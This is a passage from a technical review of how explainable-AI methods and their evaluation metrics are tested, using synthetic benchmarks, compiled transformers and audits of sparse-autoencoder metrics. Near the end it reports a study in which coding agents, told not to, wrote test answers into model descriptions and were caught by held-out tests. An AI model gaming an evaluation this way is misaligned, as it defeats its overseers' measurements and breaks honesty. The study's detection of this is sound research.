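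The result for guided backpropagation is more surprising, since its maps had stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Arras and colleagues conclude that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to be used for comparing explainers. The table also suggests that guided backpropagation does more than detect edges, because about four fifths of the highlighting it put on objects fell on the right one, whereas an edge detector would highlight them all. This agrees with Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the method passes randomisation tests when an image contains several objects and only one matters.

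These scores show each explainer at its best, because Arras and colleagues chose its settings to maximise its score on the benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as the reference input but only 0.27 with a black image, the usual choice. No one knows whether a perfectly faithful map would score 1, because the network might use an object's shadow to judge its shape, and the answer key counts shadows as background.

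### Measuring the answer on the model itself

Planting a feature in the data determines which information is useful, but a model may also need features that are uninformative by themselves, such as the suppressor variables that Haufe's group has studied. A newer approach therefore measures how important each feature is to the trained model. The FunnyBirds dataset, by Hesse and colleagues, contains cartoon birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines a bird's class. As in occlusion, a part's importance is the drop in the model's output when the part is removed, but researchers can redraw the bird without the part instead of covering it with a grey patch. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the network has already been trained on images like the edited ones.

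In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend this idea to three other kinds of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then trace each silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives a time series of up to 1,251 steps. Removing the wings changes the matching stretch of the series. For tables, they use three features with evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, and measure a feature's importance by lowering it by one level.

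The table shows how closely six of the nine tested explainers matched the known answers. A similarity of 1 means the explainer divided importance exactly as the known answer does.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | **0.98** |
| Integrated gradients | **0.38** | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
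| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.34 | **0.52** | not tested |
| LORE (fits rules near the input) | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

No explainer came close to the known answer on silhouettes or time series. On silhouettes, the ranking also depended on the metric. LIME had the lowest similarity but was the best at separating important pixels from randomly chosen ones, with an area under the curve of 0.93, while the gradient methods were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME first dividing the image into patches, which separates the bird from the background but doesn't show which part of the bird matters. KernelSHAP's near-zero score on time series may be weak evidence about Shapley values in general, because the version tested treated every time step as a separate feature.

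The gradient's near-perfect score on tables follows almost directly from how the answer is defined. Lowering a feature by one small step changes the output by roughly the slope times the step, and the slope is what the gradient measures. The labels in this test depend on whether

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)$$

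exceeds 0.6. For simplicity, suppose a model outputs this sum, and take the input $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ with steps of 0.01. The curve is almost flat at $x_1=1$, so a small step there hardly changes the sum.

| | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Share of $x_3$ | Similarity to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from one-level steps | 1% | 66% | 33% | 1 |
| Gradient | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 65% | 23% | 12% | 0.36 |

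But $x_1$ contributes 0.5 of the total 0.77, and setting it to zero would change the label. Integrated gradients describe that contribution correctly but score low because the test measures the effect of small changes to the input.

The bird tests can also miss parts that matter. If either the beak or the wings were enough to identify a bird, removing one part at a time would give both an importance of zero, as with "terrible" and "dreadful" in the film review.

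### Compiling a program into a transformer

To test explanations of a model's internal steps, researchers need to know those steps. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind developed Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

One program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model does this in two steps:

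1. An ordinary feed-forward layer marks each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all positions up to the current one.

The model also contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer that do nothing, because its design requires the two types to alternate. The model's computation is known, so an explainer that assigns importance to either of these layers is wrong.

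The drawback of compiled models is that they are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a compression step that fits the variables into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seems to have stored each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original program used a separate on/off entry for each position. Compression had made the model more realistic, but the researchers no longer had an exact answer to test explanations against.

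### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a known circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task, and assigns each of its steps to a component of a new transformer. During training, it repeatedly runs the transformer on one input while replacing one component's value with its value on another input. Training requires the output to change exactly as the known circuit predicts.

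A network can meet that requirement even if components that are supposed to be idle affect its output. Suppose the circuit computes $3x+2$ and the network has three units, $u_1=3x+2$, $u_2=x$ and $u_3=x$, with the output $u_1+u_2-u_3$. The output is always correct, and swapping $u_1$ has the right effect. But $u_2$ and $u_3$, which are supposed to be idle, only seem idle because they cancel. If the input is 1 and $u_2$ is given the value it would have for an input of 4, the output rises from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever swapping a supposedly idle component changes the output.

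Gupta and colleagues built 86 small transformers this way, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. The guarantee covers swaps between inputs from the task. When they set components to zero instead, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable, but also that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

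They then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best. The plain version of edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off ($p\approx0.0004$). An earlier comparison had found little difference between those two methods, but it used circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may not be correct. Testing against known circuits can therefore reveal differences that the earlier comparison did not show.

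### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes models with and without a known circuit. It has four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions, and five models. Four are ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Only the fifth, trained in the style of InterpBench, has a known circuit, which lets researchers check directly which connections a method got right.

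For the other four, they keep a proposed circuit and give every other component the value it would have on an altered input. The score is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for the altered input. $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If these preferences are 5, 4 and 1 respectively, the circuit recovers $3/4$ of the model's behaviour.

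A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the correct answer. With a preference of 6, it would score 1.25. Mueller and colleagues use two metrics because people disagree about whether this is good. One gives credit for the extra 0.25, which is useful for finding components that help with the task. The other counts any such excess as an error, since its purpose is to test whether a circuit accounts for everything the model does. Both metrics average over circuits of many sizes, so a method can't get the best result through a lucky choice of size.

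The best circuit-finding methods either used attribution to estimate each component's influence or learned directly which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable influence both helped.

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. If a feature holds the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, copying its value from a question whose answer comes second into another question should make the model choose the second option there. Distributed alignment search did best, but it has an advantage over SAEs because it learns from examples of the variable, while SAEs learn without being told which variable to look for. SAE features did no better than the model's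 individual neurons, which don't have that advantage either.

In the later competition, methods with more flexible, nonlinear components improved substantially on this track. But these components can do more of the computation themselves, so a good score is weaker evidence that the language model stores the variable in that form.

### From artificial models to real ones

All the models with known answers are artificial in some way, and methods that work on them may not work on an ordinary language model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each InterpBench model is very small and runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model handles many subtasks at once. InterpBench models also have too few features to test SAEs, a gap that SynthSAEBench addresses with artificial activations. Gupta and colleagues do offer some evidence that their models are realistic. The models' weights are distributed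 much like those of normally trained transformers, and ACDC's behavior on normally trained models is closer to its behavior on InterpBench models than to its behavior on compiled ones.

Defenders of these tests reply that failing one is still evidence against a method. Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, and Gupta and colleagues say the same of circuit-finding methods. Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

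The reply works only if the artificial case is easier for the method under test. Plain edge attribution patching may have failed on InterpBench because the models' gradients were tiny, which Gupta and colleagues suspect is a side effect of training the models to perfect scores. An ordinary language model might not have that problem. The failure of attention weights on the beer reviews is harder to attribute to the artificial setup, because the classifier and its training were ordinary and the planted words were the only clue to the label. Anyone who treats attention weights as attributions in a similar classifier needs a reason to expect better results on real reviews.

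Testers can also make the artificial case resemble the real one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train models that are certain to use a known feature, then check that their chosen explainer highlights it. A hospital would use the same network design and the same kind of X-rays, with new labels and a planted mark. Some of the marks should be faint, because a hospital most needs an explainer for artefacts like a small mark that nobody has noticed, and in the bird experiments SHAP gave more credit to watermarks in larger type.

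## Testing the metrics that score explanations

Psychologists, who have to measure things like anxiety without a direct measurement to check against, distinguish a test's reliability from its validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same result under the same conditions, and valid if it measures the right thing. A metric that gives erratic results can't be valid, but one that gives consistent results may still be measuring something irrelevant. For example, a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg whoever stands on it is reliable but useless for measuring weight.

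### Borrowing tests from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treat a neural network as a person sitting a battery of psychological tests. Each explainer is a test, each image is an examiner who gives all the tests, and the metric is the marking scheme. They then ask three questions about the metric:

- Does it rank the explainers in the same order on every image (inter-rater reliability)?
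- Do the scores of different explainers rise and fall together from image to image (inter-method reliability)?
- Do different metrics give similar scores to the same heat maps (internal consistency)?

Tomsett and colleagues used two metrics to score four explainers on 10,000 test images, with a network that classified small photographs with 86% accuracy. They also scored an edge detector, which does not use the network. The first metric deletes up to 100 pixels, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels, and averages the drop in the network's output. The second deletes single pixels and correlates the drops with the pixels' scores. The researchers replaced deleted pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

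To measure how consistently a metric ranks the explainers, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for deleting the 100 highest-scoring pixels and filling in the average colour. The edge detector inflated even this figure, because it consistently ranked low. Without it, alpha fell to 0.37, and with random colours as well, to 0.13. The single-pixel metric never exceeded 0.18.

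The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. Suppose explainer A beats explainer B on 55% of images. The rankings from two randomly chosen images then differ 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is only 0.01. Yet over 10,000 images, a share of 55% is far too high to be luck. A hospital could use such a metric to choose the explainer that is better on average, but a doctor couldn't use it to decide which of two heat maps to believe for one patient's scan. Tomsett and colleagues point out that people who make decisions from individual outputs often need to compare explanations case by case.

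The average correlations for inter-method reliability ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. A high correlation can occur even if the maps are poor. Some images lose their predicted class easily whichever pixels are deleted, which would make all the explainers' scores rise and fall together. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts both this test and the inter-rater test.

Internal consistency was also poor. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and highest-first deletion was no higher than 0.34 for any explainer. This could mean that the metrics are noisy, or that they test different claims about what the scores mean.

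The metrics failed most clearly on validity. When the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When the lowest-scoring pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP) did best, and gradient times input did worst. A metric that ranks an edge detector at the top is measuring something other than faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and that painting over those areas removes little information the network uses.

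The study used one network and one task, and it presents its results as proof that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues built a more general framework, MetaQuantus, around their point that a score computed from an unverified explanation is itself uncertain. When such a score looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the explanation or the metric is at fault, so the researchers conclude that a metric's validity can't be established on an ordinary network. A tester can still assess its reliability by changing the input or the model's weights and checking how this affects the prediction and then the metric's score.

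The tests use minor changes, which leave the predicted class the same, and disruptive changes, which alter it. For images, a minor change might add noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to every pixel, and a disruptive one might add noise between 0 and 1. To change the model, the tests multiply every weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 (minor) or 2 (disruptive). A good metric should react very little to a minor change and strongly to a disruptive one.

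Two measures capture this, each calculated separately for minor and disruptive changes. Intra-consistency compares a metric's scores before and after the change using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose p-value is small if the scores have shifted systematically. It equals the average p-value for minor changes, and one minus the average p-value for disruptive ones. Inter-consistency, which concerns rankings, is the share of explainers that keep their place in the ranking after minor changes, and the share of explanations whose scores get worse after disruptive ones. The overall score is the average of these four numbers, and the best possible score is 1.

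On ImageNet photographs, pixel flipping (a deletion curve) scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the group's total attribution. The table averages the results for changes to the input and changes to the weights.

| Metric | Minor change: p-value | Disruptive change: 1 − p-value | Minor change: same rank | Disruptive change: worse score | Overall |
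|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Same scores whatever happens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| New random number every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

Hedström and colleagues ran the metric in the third row to check their framework. The last row gives the calculated chance level. With three explainers, a random ranking puts each one back in its old place a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation is close to this level in every column. The settings may be partly responsible, since the metric picks groups of pixels at random and, in this experiment, filled them with random values. Its scores might therefore differ between identical runs, and using more groups should reduce that variation.

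A metric that always returns the same scores carries no information, yet its average of 0.50 is better than that of faithfulness correlation. Hedström and colleagues point out that the tests with disruptive changes identify such a metric. A reader can see this only by looking at the four numbers separately.

### What an average p-value measures

If a change has no systematic effect on a metric's scores, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Even a good metric will therefore average only 0.5 on this number after a minor change, unless its scores barely move. If its other three numbers were perfect, its overall score would be 0.875.

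This is a deduction from how p-values work, but the published ImageNet results fit it well. They contain 20 average p-values for minor changes, two for each of ten metrics. Sixteen lie between 0.39 and 0.59, and the mean of all 20 is 0.50. The limit affects pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Leaving out the p-values for minor changes widens the gap to 0.76 against 0.47.

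The complexity metric, which measures how evenly an attribution is spread over the image, averaged only 0.17 and 0.22, although it ranked the explainers identically after every minor change. This is likely because noise spreads every map out very slightly, and the Wilcoxon test detects even a tiny shift if its direction is consistent. A metric whose scores changed a lot, but rose as often as they fell, would average 0.5. Comparing the size of the changes with the differences between explainers would be more useful.

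The tests with disruptive changes also assume that explanations get worse when the model is disrupted. For a linear model with zeros as the reference input, the attribution $w_ix_i$ exactly predicts the effect of every removal, whatever the weights are. If someone randomises the weights and recomputes the attribution, a valid faithfulness metric should give it a perfect score both times, but MetaQuantus would penalise the metric for not changing its score. Hedström and colleagues accept that nobody can verify how explainers behave after a disruption, and they don't expect real metrics to reach 1 on this part.

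### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers who design sparse autoencoders usually compare them on a suite of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its metrics, three of which have not come up so far:

- sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its classifiers more carefully.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It then switches off the $N$ SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
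- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the $N$ features that matter most for recognising one profession, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that profession than the classifiers for others.

SCR and TPP usually use $N=10$. The other metrics are ordinary sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL, a test of causal editing.

Chanin ran every metric five times on a single SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the results is noise in the metric.

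| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the gap between two SAEs, each tested once, that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. For SCR, the standard deviation of one run is 0.008, so that of the difference between two runs is $0.008\sqrt2\approx0.011$. The standard deviation is itself an estimate from five runs, which calls for a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96. Hence

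$$2.78\times\sqrt2\times0.008\approx0.031.$$

If one SAE scores 0.174 and another 0.195, the gap of 0.021 is too small to show that the second is better. For TPP, the gap needed to show a difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Running each SAE $S$ times and averaging lowers the threshold to $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one run and $t$ is the cutoff for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. For SCR, this gives about 0.018 with three runs per SAE and 0.012 with five. Chanin's text gives lower thresholds for repeated runs, but they do not follow from this formula. The noise also differs up to twofold between SAEs, so comparing SAEs with close scores requires rerunning those SAEs.

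**Training.** Chanin then trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored each at 28 points during training. With $N=500$, SCR and TPP both declined as training went on, which would suggest that training an SAE less is better. At the usual setting of $N=10$, SCR still declined for two of the four. These declines are a warning sign but don't prove that the metrics are bad, because training doesn't reward an SAE for useful features, so its features could in principle become less useful as training continues.

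SAE designers usually compare much more similar candidates. Chanin therefore trained four versions of one design, changing only one setting, with three random seeds for each version. Only 7 of 34 scores varied between versions by more than chance would explain. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the others are two sae-probes scores and RAVEL's "disentangle" score. On several of the remaining metrics, including SCR at $N=10$, each of the three seeds produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each version once would have picked a winner more or less by luck.

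**Known features.** To test validity, Chanin needed SAEs whose true quality was computable. These came from SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, designed to imitate the activations of a language model. It has 16,384 known features, each with its own direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. An artificial activation is the sum

$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b,$$

where $b$ is a constant and about 34 of the strengths $c_i$ are above zero on average. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only if a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

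The benchmark measures an SAE's quality in two ways. The first pairs each of the SAE's directions with a different true direction and averages the cosine similarities. The second uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how closely the inputs that activate each SAE feature match those that activate its true counterpart. An SAE can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, so quality isn't a single number even when every true feature is known. Suppose a true feature is active on 10 inputs, and its SAE counterpart is active on those 10 and on 30 others. The direction may be perfect, but precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so F1 is only 0.4.

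Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three metrics. The table shows how well the metrics' rankings of the SAEs matched the rankings by true quality.

| Metric | Rank correlation with quality of directions | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, four features | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
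| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

(The probing row is for tasks that ask whether one common feature is active.)

At its usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions and a strong negative correlation with F1. SCR looks acceptable at $N=10$, but Chanin also scored a perfect oracle, an SAE with 4,096 true directions and exactly the right activations, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A designer who kept improving an SAE's SCR score could therefore make it less like the oracle. SCR possibly ranks the oracle low because the oracle needs only one or two features to represent the unwanted attribute, so switching off ten also removes other information.

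SCR's correlation also depended on the artificial model. It was 0.90 on one variant and −0.10 on another in which features were active more often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed, so both are rough estimates.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, and found sae-probes the most reliable metric overall. It was among the least noisy, and it separated the four different SAEs better than any other metric except those for reconstruction. The evidence for its validity is more indirect, because the artificial tests used ordinary sparse probing instead of sae-probes. Ordinary sparse probing with 16 features also missed differences between SAEs on the single-feature tasks, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 although the quality of their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

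sae-probes also can't detect damage to half of an SAE. Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that every feature pointed in the wrong direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and the scores for ordinary probing and automated interpretability hardly moved either, because all three depend only on when features are active. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR from 0.21 to zero. Someone who wants to steer a model needs the directions to be right, so sae-probes is not enough for that purpose, however steady it is. An SAE with random weights still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, which is the figure to compare other scores with, rather than zero.

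### Known answers for fidelity metrics

Decision trees can also be used to test metrics when there are no labels. A tree makes its prediction through a series of yes/no questions, so anyone can see which features it used. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. The trees had to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contained. The explanation for each image was the set of pixels the tree checked, weighted by an impurity criterion, which is the measure used to choose the tree's questions.

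Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used four metrics, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, to score explanations that were correct by construction. They therefore expected perfect scores, but the best metric was 30% away from the expected value. They conclude that current fidelity metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

The tree shows which pixels it checked, but not how much each one should count. Suppose a tree's output is 1 if pixels $a$ and $b$ are both bright, 0.8 if only $a$ is bright, and 0 if $a$ is dark. In the training images, $b$ is bright half the time and $a$ is bright in all but 1 image in 200. Because $a$ almost never varies, splitting on it barely reduces the average impurity, and $b$ gets at least twice the weight of $a$. But in an image where both are bright, darkening $a$ lowers the output by 1, while darkening $b$ lowers it by only 0.2. A metric based on removing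 pixels would correctly give this supposedly perfect explanation a poor score.

Black backgrounds cause a similar problem. A tree may check a pixel that is black. That pixel is part of the explanation, but a metric that removes pixels by turning them black will measure no effect from removing it.

A perfect score may also be impossible because a tree, like the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, can combine its features so that no set of scores predicts the effect of every removal. The 30% shortfall therefore reflects the choice of weights and the limits of attributions in general, as well as the faults of the metrics. A fairer test would damage the correct explanation step by step and check that the metric's score gets worse each time, as Zheng and colleagues did with noise when they tested F-Fidelity. Trees would suit this test better than neural networks because the tester knows at least which pixels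 belong in the explanation.

### What each kind of test can miss

Reconstruction error is a reliable metric, but it can mislead because it measures reconstruction, which isn't what most people want from an SAE. In Chanin's comparison of four SAEs, it differed between SAEs by about 14 times as much as it fluctuated during training, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes. A tester who looked only at consistency would choose reconstruction error. But on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matching Pursuit SAE improved its reconstructions by exploiting overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. The Matryoshka SAE learned the best features but reconstructed the activations poorly.

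Hedström and colleagues say that a reliable metric need not be valid. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that reliability frameworks start from assumptions, which researchers don't agree on, about how a good metric behaves.

Validity tests have the opposite weakness. They measure the right thing, but on a model built to be measurable. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a fixed direction and activations are simple sums of features. SAEs rely on this assumption, but it may be only partly true of language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call the benchmark a lower bound, since a design that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work elsewhere. SCR's failure counts against it for the same reason, though passing would not have shown that it works on Gemma. Automated interpretability and RAVEL can't be tested this way because artificial features have no meaning in words.

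Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their artificial data are realistic because the data reproduce patterns seen in real models, such as the strong results of Matryoshka SAEs. Some of those patterns come from SAEBench, the suite that the data then helped to audit. This weakens the argument for realism, but a metric that gives the perfect SAE a mediocre rank is still flawed.

### Choosing a metric

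The cheapest checks come first in this procedure, and a metric that fails one doesn't need the rest.

1. Decide whether the metric has to compare explainers on average or judge individual explanations. For individual explanations, it needs a high alpha as well as a stable average.
2. Choose the settings, such as the replacement colour or the number of features, before scoring any explainer. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, list adjusting the settings to get a desired result among the ways people can manipulate these metrics.
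3. Score some explanations that must be bad, such as random scores, an edge detector's output or the heat map of a different image. Drop the metric if any of them comes near the top.
4. Damage the part of the explanation that matters for the intended use, as Chanin did by shuffling the decoder, and check that the score falls.
5. Run the metric at least five times on the same explanation with different seeds, and calculate the smallest reliable difference. If the metric involves no randomness, use different samples of inputs instead.
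6. Repeat the comparison with other reasonable settings. If the winner changes, find out why before reporting one.
7. Build a model with a known answer that resembles the real one as closely as possible. Check that the correct explanation comes first and that increasingly damaged versions score increasingly badly.
8. Report the metrics that remain separately, with the spread over inputs as well as the mean. If two of them disagree, say which claim each one tests, since an average of the two would test neither.

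## Finding circularity when one explainer judges another

A metric can pass every check in the previous section and still be unsuitable for evaluating a particular explainer, because the two may rely on the same assumption. A test is circular if it relies on that shared assumption in such a way that the explainer would pass even if the assumption were false.

Suppose a network looks for collapsed lungs. Air that has leaked around a lung appears black on an X-ray, so the network responds mainly to a dark region, and slightly to a bright marker in the corner. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the marker and $x_2$ the brightness of the region, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the output be

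$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.2x_1+0.8(1-x_2).$$

One patient's X-ray has a white marker and a black region, so the model outputs 1. An explainer that removes parts of the image by painting them black gives the marker a score of 0.2 and the region a score of 0, because the region is already black. A deletion test that also uses black paint gives the same ranking a better score, because removing the marker first produces a smaller area under the deletion curve.

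| Paint | Drop without the marker | Drop without the region | Deletion area, marker first | Deletion area, region first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.2 | 0 | **0.85** | 0.95 |
| Grey | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.825 | **0.675** |
| White | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.4** |

With grey or white paint, the opposite ranking scores better on the test. The black version is still useful for catching a programming mistake that attached the scores to the wrong parts. But it can't reveal that black is a bad stand-in for "absent" on this X-ray, because the explainer and the test both depend on that choice. Repeating the test won't help either, since a circular test can be perfectly reliable in the sense that MetaQuantus measures.

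Circularity also arises when developers train an explainer on the metric that later scores it, or when people treat agreement among explainers as evidence. The same problem occurs when a language model judges an explanation without access to the model being explained, or when it already knows the expected answer.

### A score the method can't lose

If a bank used Shanklin and colleagues' metric for credit notices to defend the method behind the notices, the defense would be circular. The metric uses the same reference applicant as the bank's method, and it replaces factors in groups, which it weights to match the Shapley value.

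Take the imagined applicant for whom delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds of default, inquiries add 2.5, and credit history and utilisation add 4 only in combination. Working through all 14 groups of factors gives these scores:

| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | **0.69** |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 2 | 0.43 |

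The notice that the bank's method would send is bound to rank first, because the metric always ranks notices of the same length by their average Shapley value. The score therefore can't support the doubtful step, which is the decision to split the joint effect of 4 equally. Shanklin and colleagues designed the metric to expose such choices, so the circularity is harmless in their use of it.

### Training on the metric

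In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to produce explanations. They collect explanations from up to 14 existing methods, score each one on ten faithfulness metrics, and discard any that falls below a threshold on even one metric. The network first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. It then learns to give scores that correlate with the drop in the explained model's output when groups of features are removed. On each of 12 tasks involving images, text and tables, the network had the best or joint-best average rank across the same ten metrics used to filter its training explanations.

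The test inputs were new, so the network did learn something general about how to score well. But this comparison can't show whether a high score means a faithful explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP were also weak competitors because they had only ten samples per explanation, too few for a linear model to reliably separate the effects of a review's many words.

Guo and colleagues defend the shared metrics with a theorem that an explanation is optimal on all ten metrics if it maximises the correlation for every possible collection of removals. But the theorem assumes that such an explanation exists, and the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$ doesn't have one. Removing nothing lowers the output by 0 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 4, so maximising the correlation over these two removals requires $x_2$ to score above zero. Removing $x_1$, removing $x_2$ and removing both lower the output by 5,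 4 and 5. Over these three removals, the correlation is perfect only if the scores predict the same drop for removing both features as for removing $x_1$ alone, which requires $x_2$ to score zero.

Training on a metric can also lead to cheating. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents repeatedly rewrote a prediction model to make it both accurate and easy for a language model to understand. To measure understanding, the researchers gave GPT-4o a printed description of the model and asked questions such as what the model would predict for a certain input. The agents could see 43 of these tests during development. The researchers told them not to write the answers into the description, but some of the models they produced had descriptions that contained the answers.

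The researchers caught this with 157 tests that the agents had not seen. The cheating models scored much worse on those, while the other models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.65. New questions protect well against memorised answers, but they don't remove a weakness that all the questions share. For instance, some of the winning models print a simplified equation but use a more precise one to predict, so a reader can find the printed equation easy to follow and still learn only an approximation of the model.

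The evolved models also helped AI agents analyse data, raising their scores on a benchmark by 8% to 73%. GPT-4o graded those analyses too, but it compared them with work by human experts, so its own biases matter less. To check the original tests, Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two other language models, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.83 and 0.85.

### When explainers agree

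It seems natural to run several explainers and trust what they agree on. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. They counted it as disagreement when explainers ranked different features highest, put features in a different order or gave them different signs. They didn't count differences in the numbers alone, because nearly all of them considered the numbers incomparable.

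Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

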